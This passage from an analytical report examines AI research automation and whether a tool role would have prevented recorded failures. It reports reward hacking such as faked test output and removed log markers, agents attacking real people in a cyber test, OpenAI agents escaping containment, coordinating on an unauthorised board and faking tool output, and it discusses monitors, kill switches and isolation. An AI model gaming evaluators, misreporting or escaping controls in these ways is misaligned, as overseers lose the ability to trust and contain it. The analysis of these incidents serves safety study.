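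Anthropic describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. People supply the goal and often leave the method to Claude. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the one causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. An AI that could only return suggestions would have needed someone to run every test.

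In terms of the five questions used earlier to place a system between tool and agent, people at Anthropic still pick most of the problems, but AI runs much of the code and increasingly directs the work between human instructions. The speed-up therefore supports Drexler's view that research can accelerate while people set the goals. It doesn't show that research could accelerate as much if AI only proposed changes and people or fixed programs carried them out.

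Anthropic's code output suggests that it might not. The amount of code per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024, although staff were already copying snippets from chatbots. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of just suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. This is what Gwern's argument predicts. But the models also became much more capable over the same period, so the figures can't show how much of the increase came from letting them act.

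Both companies are delegating more work to AI. Google DeepMind's fully delegated share would reach half of all changes about three and a half years after September 2026 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or after about 16 months if it kept growing by the same proportion each month. Two measurements are too few to tell which is more likely. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role at Anthropic. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* reports that specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that they expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months, but people at these companies have not been reliable judges of their own speed.

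At Google DeepMind, a person checks every change before release. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude produces more code, an effect that Amdahl's law predicts. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change at Anthropic before it can be merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai failures. The reviewer is therefore a valuable addition to human review but a poor replacement for it.

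## Failures in tests and in use, and whether a tool role would have prevented them

Human checks are worth the delay if they stop failures that would otherwise do harm. In some recorded failures, an AI returned a program with a false score and people believed the score. These failures required no action outside the search. In 2026, AI agents also broke into other organisations' computers. A tool role would have prevented most of what those agents did to outsiders, but not all the false scores, because some came from AI that was already in a tool role.

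### Speed-ups that weren't real

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a search system that rewrites a neural network's operations as faster kernels for Nvidia chips. It logs the kernels it has optimised and combines them in a final stage (Clark 2025, *Import AI 401*). Sakana said the system could make code run 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

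Users of the social network X tried the kernels. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle mistake in the code. Sakana then explained in a correction, reprinted in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, that a memory flaw in the evaluator had let the system avoid the correctness check in some cases, and that the system had found other flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, closed many of the loopholes and said it would revise its paper and results.

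Other kernel searches have had similar problems. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common ways that models game a benchmark for GPU code. Some kernels do nothing, and the evaluator reads a correct answer that an earlier calculation left in memory. In other cases the model writes a new kernel, but the program calls an existing function instead.

Simple arithmetic is enough to detect the most obvious cases of skipped work. A kernel that has to read three gigabytes from memory, on a chip that can read three terabytes a second, needs at least a thousandth of a second. If it finishes sooner, it skipped some of the work. But a kernel that skips only a tenth of the work would pass this check and look like a modest, believable improvement.

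None of this requires an AI that wants to cheat, because a search that keeps the fastest result also favors errors that make a result look fast. Suppose one proposed kernel in 1,000 contains an error that makes it look 50 times as fast, while correct kernels are at most twice as fast. Someone who tries a single kernel will almost never get one with the error. A search that tries 1,000 and keeps the fastest will end with a false result 63% of the time, and one that tries 5,000 will almost always do so.

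### False test records

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, sometimes wrote false test output showing that its code had passed when it had not run the tests. This output stayed in the agent's context, so the agent went on as if the code worked.

The researchers then asked the system to fix this fault in itself. They scored each new agent with a check that looked for certain markers in its logs. Some of the changes reduced the false records, but one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the researchers had told it to leave them alone. They caught this because the archive kept every version of the code, so they could trace what had changed.

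The way language models work is probably enough to explain the false records, since a model trained to continue text can continue it with a plausible test result. The agent was able to remove the markers because of a design fault, which let it edit code that its own evaluation depended on.

A second evaluator that the search never uses can help detect gaming. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this method to thousands of attempts by three models, in five agent set-ups, to optimise kernels and other algorithms. The agent sees only a score that takes little compute, and the researchers also run its code on held-back real tasks. If the visible score rises while the score on the held-back tasks stays level or falls, the agent has gamed the evaluator. The method fails if both evaluators have the same flaw. If Sakana had timed its kernels on new tasks with the same faulty memory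 handling, the false speed-ups could have appeared there too.

### How often current models cheat

Researchers usually call evaluator gaming "reward hacking", and several groups now measure how often models do it. The most recent figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also does private evaluations for AI developers.

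Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance would be 98%.

The scenarios resemble an agent-directed search more than they resemble AlphaEvolve, because their agent works through a task and can look for an easier way to pass the check, whereas AlphaEvolve's models only return an edit. A rate per attempt also leaves out the effect of keeping the highest scorer from thousands of attempts. A model that rarely cheats could still produce a false winner if the search runs long enough. Gray Swan can count only the cheating it recognises. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise warns that its own review of cheating in agent tests may have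 missed some cases.

Models often reveal in their written reasoning that they are cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks in which they could cheat by skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby information or tampering with the evaluation. The model's reasoning included an explicit justification in 72% of the cases of cheating, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore catch many cases, but it would have less evidence in the other 28%.

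### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Besides fooling an evaluator, agents with more access can act against people outside the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks, for example to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

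In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm.

Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Mythos 5 was about one in five, but the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left in public. Some of the task instructions also contained an error that made the task look impossible to solve as intended. The error can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

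AISI later replayed the incident to see whether the model had misunderstood its situation. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of the work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. When researchers asked the model whether the attack would be harmful, it often agreed, yet it attacked when they let it continue. Its reasoning also mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse.

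That result also matters for tools, because Karnofsky expected people to be able to trust a tool's account of its own reasoning, and here a model's reasoning was biased towards the plan it was already following. The problem also varies between models. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, against 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Because the agent had already reached that point in every replay, the figures don't predict how often a new run would end in an attack.

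### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Earlier in July, agents at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack software. It had reduced their safeguards but had controls in place to keep them off the internet. The agents got past those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

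*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. One agent decided that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours, agents on the board had a cheat that worked for the whole benchmark. About 1,200 agents used the board over the next few days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

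The agents' most common reason for joining the break-in was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. They wrongly believed that it would reject answers they had clearly obtained by cheating. The break-in therefore grew out of evaluator gaming, the same fault that had embarrassed Sakana, but these agents had far more freedom to act. There were false records here too, with more than 7% of the transcripts showing tool output that an agent had deliberately faked, though the examples investigators saw were trials of the method and easy to spot. The agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

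The investigation was narrow. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to their summary, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the extent of the break-in or how well the safeguards had worked. Nearly all their data came from 7–13 July, so the figures mostly describe one week, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards in training since May.

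As a result, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

### The September pause

OpenAI then built what it called an offline world, a stored copy of web pages in which models could learn to browse and use applications. On 20 September, a model in training got out of it, and the company paused frontier training. The model had reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The breach was much smaller than the one in July, but it happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

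During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents search for weaknesses. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines holding them, and a hidden way to communicate with each other, but no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors noticing. OpenAI fixed what it could, shared fixes with open-source projects and resumed training on 1 October, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

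Anthropic describes four containment failures of its own, all in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found no other case as serious.

### What a tool role would have changed

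The table compares the failures and what could have stopped each one.

| Failure | Access the system had | Would a tool role have stopped it? | What else could have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's false speed-ups | Wrote kernels for a fixed program to run | No, it was already in one | An evaluator that submitted code can't affect, and a separate retest |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine's false test records | Ran commands and edited its own code | Not the false records; possibly the removal of markers, if someone had read the change first | Logs and checks outside the agent's code |
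| AISI's test | Open internet, with cyber filters off | Yes, if people had approved each outside action | A restricted network and live monitoring |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Code execution and shared internal services | Yes for the break-in, no for attempts to game the scorer | Better isolation between agents, and earlier intervention |
| OpenAI's September breach | Tools inside an offline copy of the web | Yes | Tighter containment |
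| Anthropic's four incidents | Open internet, by mistake | Yes, if people had approved each outside action | A check of the connection before each test |

Where the answer is "yes", a tool role would also have ruled out something useful. AISI and OpenAI wanted to know what agents could do in an attack, and they couldn't have learned this from a system that only makes suggestions. Agents that design algorithms seldom need outside access, so denying it to them would sacrifice much less.

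All the incidents with outside victims happened in cybersecurity tests, where developers had asked models to carry out attacks and had removed some of the usual safeguards. These incidents show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs in agents that design algorithms. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. This list can't be used to calculate a rate either, because it covers only cases that someone noticed and reported, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident.

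### When people accept the bad output

Sakana's staff had the code and the scores and could have rejected the results, but they published them. Outsiders found the error by running the kernels with their own tests. An approval step would have helped only if the reviewer had done the same, since the evaluator's report listed the kernels as fast and correct.

This error was also easy to settle because a kernel's output, unlike a training rule's, can be compared with a right answer. A training rule that scored well because some of the test data had leaked into training would still produce a working model. Engineers might discover the mistake only after they had paid for a large training run and the model did worse than they expected.

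A person reviewing the Darwin Gödel Machine's work would also have seen a record showing that the tests had passed, and a busy reviewer usually relies on such a record instead of repeating the tests. Reviewers need accurate information to use a veto well, so a program that the AI can't alter has to run the tests and write the logs.

AISI's case looks like a clear success for limits on access, and it also tested a human veto. The maintainer of the open-source project received the malicious code as a proposal, which is what an AI in a tool role returns, and rejected it despite the invented supporters. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Reviewers may find it harder to be so careful at Anthropic, where human code review is already a bottleneck.

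A model with no outside access could put harmful code into the work it returns to its own users. Greenblatt's example of the most severe deception at OpenAI was of this general type, a malicious code change with a misleading description. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a related problem in tasks where models speed up existing software. A change can give correct results on every test and run nearly as fast as an expert's version, but still have gamed the tests. An approval process based on those tests would accept such a change.

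### Restrictions since the incidents

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. This limits the models to a tool role in one respect, because it narrows the ways they can affect the world. Inside the closed environment, they still run code, use browsers and pursue tasks over many steps. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI says that training and most evaluations don't need the internet. The restriction may therefore hinder research only slightly. The company plans to keep it until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not specified what those safeguards would have to achieve.

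The isolation isn't complete, because some monitoring and testing still require outside connections. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI says its monitors currently catch every attempt to get around its security, but accepts that stronger models may find weaknesses the company doesn't know about. The claim about the monitors is hard to test, since attempts they missed might not appear in OpenAI's count.

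OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second restriction, which is a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its public release. This applies the tool role to the result of training, since people decide whether to adopt the new model. It guards against a harmless-looking training rule that produces a harmful agent, but only if the tests reveal the harm. OpenAI also uses models in sandboxes during the research stage, before the first review. The company says that its new requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. It doesn't estimate the total delay.

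OpenAI has also made agents easier to stop with its Control Room system, which can cut off a research job from further model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the work is safe enough. Stopping an agent is different from keeping it in a tool role, because the agent acts freely until someone intervenes.

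The decision to intervene can take much longer than 35 seconds. Under rules that OpenAI described in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a problem within another 30 minutes. An hour might have been enough in July, when the agents took up to four hours to find a general cheat, but only if a monitor had noticed the first messages. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room or how many alerts were false.

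On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a new restriction that he called an experiment. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, so staff have a chance to study the model before using it to help build its successor.

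The two-week wait is not a tool-role limit, because it leaves the model's access and authority unchanged afterwards. Researchers can also keep using the previous model in the meantime. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic is watching and that the company decides what counts as safety research. The second objection is serious, because work on monitoring or on training models to follow instructions can also make them more capable.

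There are no results yet, but rough arithmetic suggests that the wait slows research only slightly. Suppose Anthropic finishes such a model every 60 days and each one makes research 20% faster than the last. Using the older model for the first 14 days would reduce the average pace by about 4%. The slowdown would be greater if new models came more often or brought larger gains, and a developer under competitive pressure would then have more reason to shorten the wait.
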